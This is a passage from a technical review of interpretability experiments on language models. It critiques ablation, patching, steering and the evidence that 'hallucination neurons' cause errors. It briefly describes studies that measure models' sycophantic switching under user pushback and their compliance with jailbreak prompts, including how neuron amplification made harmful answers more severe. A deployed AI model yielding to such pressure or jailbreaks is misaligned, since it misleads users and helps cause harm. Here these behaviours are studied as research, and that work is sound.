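- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace of the activations that seems to carry a chosen variable, then replaces the activity in that subspace with its value on a second input.

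Grant and colleagues compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this shows only that divergence is common, not that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

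The autoencoder result matters for experiments on learned features because reconstruction changes the model's state even before a feature is removed. Experimenters should therefore compare the ablated run with a run that uses the reconstruction and keeps every feature. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses this baseline.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

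Grant and colleagues call a divergence v harmless if it doesn't change the result of the computation f that follows the intervention, meaning f(x + v) = f(x) for all states x of interest. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 7 is harmless, even if 7 never occurs alongside the rest of that state.

A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how this can mislead. Its state has four numbers, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

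u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs class A if the units' sum is positive and class B otherwise. To change the output from B to A, an experimenter adds the average natural A state minus the average natural B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | a, b, c, d | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
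| Second natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

If A stood for a hallucinated answer, the experimenter would count two successes, even though the first depends entirely on u₃, which no natural state activates.

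Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and testing again. Here the output returns to B, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. But the second success also fails this test, even though it worked through u₁, a unit that natural A states do use. This happens because the nearest mixture for both patched states is the average of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which this network classifies as B.

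Divergence can also cause what Grant and colleagues call dormant changes, which appear only in some contexts. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. Natural states produce C only when this value exceeds 1.25, but the first patched state produces it above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss the change.

Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. If an engineer claims only that a patch can switch a behaviour on, it doesn't matter if the patch works through a hidden pathway. But that pathway undermines a claim that the patched component causes the behaviour in ordinary use. Similarly, a change that doesn't affect the final output is harmless to a claim about the output, but may undermine a claim about what an intermediate layer computes.

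How far an intervention moves a model from its natural states is a poor guide to whether the result is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models and found that common measures of distance at the point of intervention did not reliably show which successful interventions depended on those pathways. In unmodified models, they found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons outside their natural range, though their check could miss unnatural combinations of values that are individually in range.

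### A penalty for divergence

To reduce divergence in DAS, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to its training. For each intervention, they average natural states in which the variables already have the values that the intervention is supposed to produce. If ĥ is the altered state and h* is this average, the penalty is

½ × (distance between ĥ and h*)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of ĥ and h*)

The search then minimises its usual error plus the penalty multiplied by a weight, ε. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without reducing the share of interventions that had the predicted effect.

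They also tested a version that penalises only the dimensions carrying the variables, using a small classifier trained on artificial data. Training with the penalty alone, instead of the usual objective, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised the interventions' success rate from 99.7% to 99.9%. On classes left out of the search, the learned subspaces with less divergence did better. Divergence explained 73% of the variance in success across 30 training runs, but only some of those runs used the penalty, so part of the correlation may reflect the training method.

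Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence and may leave hidden pathways. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values. The penalty works by changing which subspace the search selects, so it cannot help an experimenter who has already chosen a neuron to set to zero.

### What amplification can show

Some experimenters multiply a component's activation instead of removing it. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15. The learned feature from earlier has a value of 6 on a hallucinated answer and 4 on a faithful one, so tripling the 6 adds 12, six times the natural difference. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, where the hallucinated value is +1 and the faithful value is −1, the tripled value is +13. Even a 10% increase, to 6.6, is a dose of +1.6, though other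 natural inputs might well reach that value.

If hallucinations increase after the tripling, the experimenter has learned how the later layers respond to a value of 18. A later neuron that responds only to values above 10 could cause the whole increase, in which case the difference between 4 and 6 would have no effect.

The contributions of some of the counterweights described earlier can reverse sign under intervention. In the intact model, one Qwen2.5-7B neuron in Ahmad and colleagues' verdict experiments contributed −5.7 to the combined margin for correct verdicts on a true statement and its false partner. Its contribution rose to +8.7 as they pushed the upstream signal past its opposite value, over a range extending to a dose of −7. An experimenter who looked only at the extreme setting would conclude that the neuron supports correct verdicts, although it normally opposes them.

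Large changes also tend to make the model's text worse. In steering, a related technique, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that this vector often has to be at least as long as the activation, and that stronger steering risks making the output less fluent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that general capability declines as activations leave the region they normally occupy. Less coherent text may contain more false statements, which would raise the hallucination count.

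### Why a graded response is still informative

Amplification can still provide useful evidence. General damage is an unlikely explanation if false answers become steadily more common as an experimenter raises an activation and less common as they lower it, while the model's other abilities remain intact.

Networks also tolerate some unnatural states. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted artificial activations into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Those that matched the average and correlations of natural activations often shrank in the next layers, where natural ones usually grow. Over further layers, the growth of these artificial activations approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move an unnatural state towards regions that natural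 states occupy.

They propose that steering works by moving a state from one such region, or basin, into another. To test this, they steered Llama from English to Chinese, adjusting the strength for each token so that the state landed in the neighbouring basin. On text from a source not used for tuning, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. A vector of fixed strength can therefore overshoot the basin on some tokens and fall short on others.

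Error correction in later layers makes amplifying a component less likely to break the model's output, but it also makes coherent output weaker evidence of the component's normal role. If later layers pull the amplified state into a basin for a different kind of input, the model may write fluent text suited to that input. This would look like a specific effect of the component, even though the component does not normally put the model in that basin.

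A reversible effect is weaker evidence than it first appears, too. For a small enough change,

change in margin ≈ slope × change in activation

For any component with a nonzero slope, reversing the change then reverses the effect and doubling the change doubles the effect, even if the component's activation never varies on natural inputs. To estimate how much the component contributes to the difference between two natural cases, the experimenter has to multiply the slope by the natural difference in activation. For the learned feature, this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same effect the faithful donor produced. For a component that outputs 10 on every prompt, the natural difference is zero, so its estimated contribution is zero whatever the slope.

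When the intervention is stronger, trying both signs can expose damage. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which a small change to a steering vector affects behaviour most. Steering along these directions moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. When the researchers tested whether steering could make models comply with harmful requests, these directions disrupted control with either sign.

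### How far the safeguards go

Natural donor values keep each replacement within the component's own range, but the resulting combination can still be unnatural, as the circle example shows. Replacing the whole residual stream at one token position avoids mixing coordinates within that position, but the new state may conflict with the other positions, which still encode the original prompt.

Small changes reduce this risk and let the experimenter check whether the effect grows smoothly, but they also weaken the signal, which compensation may weaken further. A straight line between two natural states can also leave the natural region if that region is curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line produced output patterns far from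 natural ones, while steering along a curve fitted to natural activations kept them close. However, a graded response should not be a requirement, because if Finlayson and colleagues are right about basins, moving a whole state gradually could leave the answer unchanged until the state crosses a boundary.

Random components are a useful control only if they are comparable to the suspected ones. Suppose the suspected neurons have activations near 6 and the random ones near 0.1. Zeroing the random neurons would hardly change anything, so the suspected ones would look special even if any disturbance of that size had the same effect. Matching the size of the disturbance may not be enough, because Azizi and colleagues found evidence that a model can be far more sensitive to disturbances in some directions than in others. A stricter control also matches the layer and the overall change in the model's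 predictions, as Gong and colleagues did with their random sets of three heads.

Testing a model's unrelated abilities after an ablation can reveal general damage. The study of linguistic violations zeroes features linked to ungrammatical sentences. It requires that this ablation affect ungrammatical sentences more than ablating an equal number of random features does, leave grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and produce a larger gap between the two kinds of sentence than the random ablation does.

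This check needs particular care for hallucination, because models may hallucinate most on questions where no answer leads by a large margin. Suppose an ablation shifts every margin by 1 in a random direction. A well-known fact with a margin of 5 survives, but a guess with a margin of 0.5 may flip. The experimenter would see hallucinations change while general knowledge stayed intact, and might conclude that the component is specific to hallucination. Comparing questions with similar margins, or measuring the margins themselves, would reveal that the disturbance is general.

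### A worked case: where a model stores its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied several of these safeguards at once in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which examines whether a model computes its confidence when asked or has already stored it by the end of its answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had produced earlier, and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

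They first replaced the answer's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, with averages from other questions. On 200 questions where the model had been confident, its stated confidence fell to the lowest step. They then restored the original residual stream at one position and one layer, and calculated

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the line break immediately after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none of it (−1.4%). If confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.27.

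The corruption changed the states at the two positions by similar amounts. At both, the cosine similarity between the original and corrupted states was 0.999, and the corrupted vector had 94% of the original length at the line break and 98% at the next token. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that generic off-distribution effects cannot explain their results. The comparison is evidence against the idea that any change of this size, anywhere in the prompt, would alter the confidence rating. But two changes of equal size can have very different effects, since later layers may be much more sensitive to one than to the other.

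Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure here. Across ordinary questions, 90% of pairs of states at the line break had similarities between 0.998 and 1.000, so states that encode quite different levels of confidence could all fall within the natural range. Kumaran and colleagues steered the model with a vector contrasting high and low confidence, at several strengths. At strength 2 the similarity was 0.999, but at strength 5 it fell to between 0.992 and 0.994 at the line break, below the natural range, although they describe all their interventions as well within it. The results at strength 2 are therefore safer evidence, and steering at that strength also raised or lowered stated confidence according to the sign of the vector.

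A swap experiment provides a better control. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the state at the line break with the state from another question, matched for length. Any swap introduces foreign content, so they compared donors whose confidence was the same as the recipient's with donors whose confidence was the opposite. Opposite-confidence donors shifted the rating towards their own level, and this shift was larger than the change caused by same-confidence donors. General disruption should be similar in both conditions, so it cannot easily account for the difference. Swaps at the next token had no such effect, even though a simple classifier could also decode the model's confidence from that position.

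In a second model, Magistral Small, restoring the activation at the line break again recovered confidence, but replacing it with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the control position. Magistral writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers found similar information about confidence at the end of that reasoning, which the model could have used instead. A researcher who used only ablation would have concluded that the line break didn't matter.

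These experiments concern the model's stated confidence in an answer, not why the answer is right or wrong. The line break comes after the answer, so the model's state there cannot have caused a false answer. Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the last token before the answer, where the model's state produces the answer's first word, and stated confidence did not change.

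## Do hallucination neurons cause hallucination?

Five other projects have intervened on neurons that predict hallucination since Gao and colleagues published their H-Neuron study in December 2025. Their results seem to conflict, but the projects measured different things, and none recorded how later layers responded.

### What the selection measures

To select the H-Neurons, Gao and colleagues scored each neuron by the size of its contribution relative to its layer's total output. They averaged this score over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over the other tokens, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier's positive examples were only the answer tokens of wrong responses. They used the answer tokens of right responses and all other tokens as negative examples, to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence.

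The score measures only size, so a neuron that pushes hard towards the right answer can get the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards a wrong one.

The neurons were good predictors of hallucination. The table shows how often classifiers using them labelled answers correctly. The figure after each slash is the result for an equal number of random neurons.

| Model | Neurons selected per 100,000 | General trivia (%) | Biomedical questions (%) | Invented things (%) |
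|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

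The selected neurons did worse than random ones in only one case, Llama-3.1-8B on invented things. The classifiers also predicted errors in the base versions of the models, before instruction training, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons take on this role during pretraining.

Other work confirms that small sets of neurons can predict factual errors. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) predicts these errors at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and states that it includes no causal intervention.

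### Scaling the neurons changed compliance

To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and ran the models on four tests:

- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise. The model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
- FaithEval supplies a passage containing made-up facts. The model complies if it answers from the passage.
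- The sycophancy test challenges a right answer with "I don't think that's right." The model complies if it switches to a wrong one.
- The jailbreak test wraps a harmful request in a prompt designed to get past safety training. The model complies if it helps.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, with an average slope of about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. But some models complied less at intermediate factors on FalseQA and the jailbreak test, and Gemma-3-4B became more sycophantic and then less. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling may push the model's internal state off-distribution at some points. If that can explain the dips, it could also explain some of the rises. They do not report scaling random neurons, which would help to rule this out.

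None of the four tests counts wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. The sycophancy test comes closest, but its errors follow pressure from the user. On FaithEval, a compliant answer agrees with the passage the model was given, so it is not an intrinsic hallucination as *HalluLens* defines the term.

Gao and colleagues showed that the same neurons predict wrong answers and influence compliance. They connect the two by arguing that hallucination is itself a kind of over-compliance, in which the model makes something up because the user expects an answer. That may be right, but their results leave open whether the neurons influence wrong answers.

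They did measure accuracy on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed, but they used it to choose the neurons. The strength of the classifier's penalty determines how many neurons it keeps, and they picked the strength that gave the highest sum of detection accuracy and TriviaQA performance under suppression. This favoured sets that the model could lose without getting more answers wrong. This sensibly avoids neurons that the model needs for other things, but it means that good accuracy after suppression is partly a result of the selection. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control the model effectively.

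### A replication with random controls

Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and added the missing control. According to the project's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, the classifier selected 38 neurons and reached 76.5% accuracy on held-out questions, almost the same as Gao and colleagues' 76.9%.

Tripling the neurons' activations raised compliance on FaithEval by 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 6.1). Across all scaling factors, the slope was 2.09 points per unit, compared with 0.02 for random sets of 38 neurons. The slope on FalseQA was similar, at 1.62. These results are the best evidence so far that the selected neurons have an effect of their own, although the control would be stronger if the random neurons were chosen to match the selected ones in activity.

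The model's answers changed on only 138 of 1,000 FaithEval questions. It followed the false passage at every factor on 600 of the others, and resisted it at every factor on the remaining 262. Of the 138 answers that changed, 23.2% moved towards resisting the passage.

Some of the apparent effects came from the scoring. One version of the FaithEval prompt asked for the text of the answer, but the scoring program looked for a letter. The number of answers it could not read rose from 9 when the neurons' activations were set to zero to 150 when they were tripled, so compliance seemed to fall. Rescoring those answers by their text raised the compliance estimate for tripled activations from 63.6% to 72.1%. Scoring errors like this, as well as off-distribution activity, could cause uneven curves.

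The jailbreak test had a different problem, which was that Gao and colleagues cut responses off at 256 tokens. Using the same limit, Nguyen found that harmful responses rose by 6.2 points as the neurons were amplified, but with a 5,000-token limit the rise was 3.0 points and no longer significant. At low scaling factors, the model tended to write a disclaimer first, and the short limit cut the response off before the harmful part. Amplification seems to have shortened the disclaimers and made harmful answers more severe, with less effect on their number.

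The replication also weakened the idea that a few neurons are special. *A broader thesis, built from three anchors, inside one Gemma case study*, another page from the project, reports that the neuron with the largest weight failed all six checks of its importance. With a weaker penalty, the classifier spread its positive weights over 219 neurons.

### No change in wrong answers

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether scaling such neurons changes the rate of wrong answers. They selected neurons separately for each of six domains: general trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They then scaled these neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models answered 200 new questions per domain.

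| Factor | Change in hallucination rate, same domain | Change, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0019 (p = 0.316) | +0.0001 |
| 3 | −0.0006 | −0.0042 (p = 0.535) |

Random neurons had about zero effect at every factor. If each model answered all 1,200 questions, a change of 0.0019 is about seven answers out of 3,600. The change is also in the wrong direction, since removing a cause of hallucination should reduce hallucination.

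Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons can help detect hallucination, but that changing them is not enough to control it. They see the result as consistent with distributed, redundant circuits, in which many neurons contribute and the selected few contribute only a little. The experiment did not test this explanation because it never removed the other neurons. The results would be the same if the selected neurons had no influence on the answer.

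Most of these tasks also don't test what people usually mean by hallucination. Only the trivia questions called for a free-form answer. In the other five domains, the model picked from a fixed list of labels, such as positive, neutral or negative for a financial headline, and a wrong label counted as a hallucination.

This may be why the classifiers transferred poorly. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so activity that accompanied wrong answers on code tended to accompany right answers on moral judgement. By contrast, Cavus and colleagues trained classifiers on one of three collections of factual questions and tested them on another, and every transfer scored above chance, from 0.626 to 0.868.

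### A change in the unexpected direction

Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They tested 500 questions per condition with five random seeds.

| Accuracy | Intact | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
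| MedGemma, biomedical questions | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They interpret the fall in both models' accuracy after suppression (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect beyond random baselines. But if the neurons drive wrong answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy.

The significance tests also compare suppression only with the intact model, so they show that zeroing these neurons has an effect, but zeroing random neurons may have one too. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons from the same layers produced 1.4 of the 2.4 points. The remaining point is equivalent to five questions in 500, and nobody tested whether it differs from zero. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from zeroing the selected neurons, so an arbitrary ablation can evidently move the score this far.

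General damage could explain the drops in accuracy, since doubling the neurons also lowered it in both models. Cavus and colleagues did not check the models' other abilities and call doing so the most important follow-up.

The way the neurons were selected could also explain the result. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, which are more active during wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their sets may include some that are more active during right answers. Zeroing those could easily reduce accuracy.

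Their judge also marked refusals as incorrect. If suppressing the neurons makes a model less compliant, as Gao and colleagues' theory predicts, the model might decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Accuracy would then fall even though the model was making up fewer answers. A separate count of refusals would show whether this happened.

### Medical questions and fabricated references

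In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four sets of medical questions. They steered neurons in the layer where a classifier detected hallucination best, and compared the effect with that of steering random neurons. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for the random ones, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering was not significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

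Making the intervention stronger didn't help. The log-odds of a correct answer changed by −0.0045 per unit of steering strength, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.020. For a question the model has an even chance of getting right, that interval runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.5 per unit. Vankadaru and colleagues limit their conclusion to interventions on a single layer.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* has the most encouraging result. It asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic references and checked each field against a database and the web. It selected neurons separately for each field, using a classifier that is less likely to pick one neuron arbitrarily from a correlated group. It repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons chosen more than 60% of the time, which left 30 to 224 per field. The table gives the percentage of references with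 each field correct when that field's neurons were scaled.

| Field | Intact | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

The outcome here is factual error, and for titles and authors it changed in the direction that would be expected if the neurons caused hallucination. Title accuracy was 82.8% with the neurons set to zero, 76.5% at half strength, 76.3% when left intact, 73.2% when doubled and 4.7% when quadrupled.

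However, the collapse at a factor of 4 looks like general damage. Quadrupling the title neurons also cut the share of correct author lists to zero and the share of correct DOIs (the identifiers that publishers assign to articles) to 2.4%. The random control covered only zeroing, so the effect of quadrupling random neurons is unknown.

The measured benefit of suppression also depends heavily on the baseline. Averaged over the five fields, accuracy with suppression was 8.6 points higher than with random neurons zeroed, but only 1.0 point higher than in the intact model. Most of the 8.6-point advantage comes from the damage done by the random ablations. Zeroing so few random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is odd because Vaddi and Vaddi's random controls had almost no effect.

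The sample was also small. Each condition had about 100 references (two citation styles, ten topics and five references per prompt), which gives a standard error of about 4 points for title accuracy. The paper's significance tests use the five fields as the data points. With five pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and the comparison between amplification and the intact model reached it. The comparison between suppression and random ablation had one tie, which left four pairs and a smallest possible p-value of 1/16. The paper reports that minimum as p = 0.062, but no result with four pairs could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

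### Are the experiments too small?

Low statistical power can explain the uncertainty about citations and why some of the medical comparisons were not significant. On one set of medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 hallucinated answers, so the 20% held out for the intervention would contain about 18.

Low statistical power is a poor explanation for the null result in Vaddi and Vaddi. Their p-value implies a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points and a 95% interval for the average change of roughly −0.2 to +0.6 points. The experiment could easily have detected an average change as large as the 4.5 points that tripling the neurons produced on FaithEval. It could still have missed an effect confined to one domain in one model, where a single answer moves the rate by half a point, or changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Counting the answers that changed in either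 direction would show whether such cancellation occurred.

### Did the studies test the same neurons?

The sets of neurons differ. In the same model, Gemma 3 4B, the original study selected about 35 neurons, Nguyen 38, and Cavus and colleagues nine. Vaddi and Vaddi left out the division by the layer's total output, an omission that favours neurons in layers with large outputs.

Even one group's method can select different neurons from run to run. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 (the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both sets). Two sets of 100 neurons with that similarity would share about 64.

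Choosing different neurons could therefore turn an effect into a null result. Checking this would require running the same set of neurons through both kinds of test.

### Did they measure the same thing?

The results are more consistent when grouped by the outcome measured. The original study and its replication measured compliance and found that it rose. The studies that measured correctness found no change, a small change in the wrong direction, or an uncertain improvement. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons' causal role may depend on the behaviour.

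If a model has not learned who won a tournament, suppressing its tendency to please the user cannot supply the name. At best, the model will abstain. A multiple-choice test does not offer that option, and a judge that marks refusals as wrong would record no improvement. Neurons that make a model answer when it should abstain could therefore cause many hallucinations in ordinary use without affecting these accuracy scores.

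This explanation fits the evidence, but no study has yet tested it directly by measuring fabrication, refusal and correctness separately while scaling one set of neurons.

### Small shifts that greedy decoding hides

Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs its most likely token, so an intervention can change the logits without changing any answers. Suppose a false answer's logit is 2 higher than the right answer's, and zeroing the neurons reduces the gap to 1.8. The model still gives the false answer every time. If it sampled between the two answers, the false answer's probability would fall from 88.1% to 85.8%.

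Vaddi and Vaddi used greedy decoding, so they could have missed shifts of this size. The medical study describes its slope as a change in correctness, so it could also miss a small shift in the margin. But greedy decoding cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Gao and colleagues also used it on FalseQA and FaithEval, where compliance changed. A shift that rarely changes an answer also has limited practical importance, even if it is real.

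### Duplicates that nobody removed

Cavus and colleagues found strong evidence that the selected neurons have near-duplicates. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. A classifier whose penalty pushes weights to zero tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and discard the rest, more or less arbitrarily. When they refitted the classifier with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked.

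Suppose that a false answer leads by 2, and that 100 correlated neurons each contribute 0.02 of that lead. The classifier keeps ten of them. Zeroing those ten lowers the lead by only 0.2, and the other 90 still contribute 1.8.

This is redundancy without self-repair, because no later component changes its output to compensate. A duplicate in the same layer cannot respond, since its input does not include the output of the ablated neuron. In the example, the direct effect and the total effect are both 0.2.

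Correlation between neurons is also evidence only that they carry similar information. Vankadaru and colleagues found that about 300 random neurons from one layer predicted hallucination as well as 300 selected ones. Every neuron in a layer reads the same residual stream, so a signal there will affect many of them, including neurons whose output makes no difference to the answer. An experimenter has to remove the whole group to show that its neurons together cause hallucination. Cavus and colleagues proposed a control using correlated neurons but did not run it.

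### What would show self-repair

Self-repair remains possible, but none of these studies demonstrates it, because none measured what later components did after the neurons were suppressed. In the Gemma replication, 18 of the 38 neurons were in the first 11 of 34 layers, so many later layers could have compensated. A small total effect is not by itself evidence that they did, and neither is a strong correlation with other neurons.

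Freezing the later components that seem to compensate, and leaving the rest free, is a better test than comparing direct and total effects, as McGrath and colleagues did. That comparison would not be enough here, because early neurons can matter while having almost no direct effect. Conditional co-ablation could help identify which components to freeze.

In the illustration below, a false answer again leads by 2. The first row assumes that the correlated neurons are also inert, and the last row assumes that the selected neurons have no duplicates.

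| Explanation | Lead with the set zeroed | Lead with the set zeroed and compensators frozen | Lead with the set and its correlated neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neurons do not influence the answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Duplicates share the work | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Later components compensate | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The experimenter should also zero the correlated neurons alone. If zeroing the selected set as well doesn't change the lead, the set was contributing nothing, however much the correlated neurons mattered. The test needs matched random groups as a control.

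Measuring the false answer's lead over the right answer would remove the problem with greedy decoding, and measuring its lead over "I don't know" would test the compliance theory. If suppressing the neurons made "I don't know" gain on the false answer but didn't do the same for the right answer, then the neurons help cause fabrication, and the accuracy tests measured the wrong effect.

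## What have tests on attention heads, learned features and probe directions shown?

Interventions on attention heads have changed hallucination rates much more than interventions on selected neurons, at least in models that answer questions about images. Results for learned features and probe directions are more mixed. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether an answer is wrong, from a model's activations. A probe direction is the direction in activation space along which the probe's prediction changes fastest.

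### Heads that drive and resist a false premise

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* uses questions that assume something the image contradicts, such as the presence of an object that isn't there. Each question has a neutral partner about the same image. To score a head, the researchers copied its activation from the run on the neutral question into the run on the misleading one, and calculated

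score = false answer's lead before copying − its lead after copying

The leads here are differences in log-probability, which equal differences in logits. Each score is an average over 256 examples, and a head drives the hallucination if its score is positive and resists it if the score is negative. In each of the five models, the driving scores were larger in total size than the resisting scores, by a factor of 1.51 on average. Resistance was concentrated in fewer heads, with the top five resisting heads supplying 27.2% of the total resistance and the top five driving heads supplying 14.0% of the total drive.

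The scores use matched donors, but the follow-up test set the heads to zero while the models wrote answers to 500 new examples. Zeroing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in every model, and zeroing the resisting heads raised it. Zeroing the same number of random heads as driving heads left the rate close to its original level. The researchers also tried replacing the heads' outputs with mean values, but this made the generated text unstable, so these results have not been checked with a second replacement value.

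The table shows hallucination rates before and after zeroing the driving heads. The researchers chose these heads using only false premises about objects, so the other columns show whether the effect transfers.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Objects (%) | Attributes (%) | Relations (%) | Second benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
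| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

General damage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it would have to reduce hallucination when one group of heads is ablated and increase it when the other group is ablated. The random control is weaker than it could be, because its heads came from the entire network, while the selected heads are concentrated in the middle and late layers.

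The judge counted an answer as a hallucination if it followed the false premise, whether or not it was otherwise correct, so a model that had stopped making sense would also seem to improve. The researchers acknowledge that zeroing the driving heads on every question does indiscriminate harm, and they built a version that zeroes them only when a classifier detects a conflict. With this version, accuracy on neutral questions fell by less than 2 points in three models, but by 4.7 in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA-7B. The heads stayed on for most of these questions, so the figures can't show how much zeroing harms ordinary answers.

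The researchers conclude from the transfer results that the heads support a general tendency to follow the premise. This tendency resembles the over-compliance that Gao and colleagues attribute to H-Neurons.

### What removing both groups implies

When the researchers zeroed both groups together, the hallucination rate fell between the rates from zeroing each group alone, and was often close to or above the intact model's rate. This helps distinguish two accounts of the resisting heads. Suppose the driving heads add 3 to the false answer's lead and the resisting heads subtract 2. The resisting heads might subtract 2 regardless of what the driving heads do, or they might cancel two-thirds of whatever the driving heads contribute.

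| Heads removed | Lead if resistance is independent | Lead if resistance is only a response |
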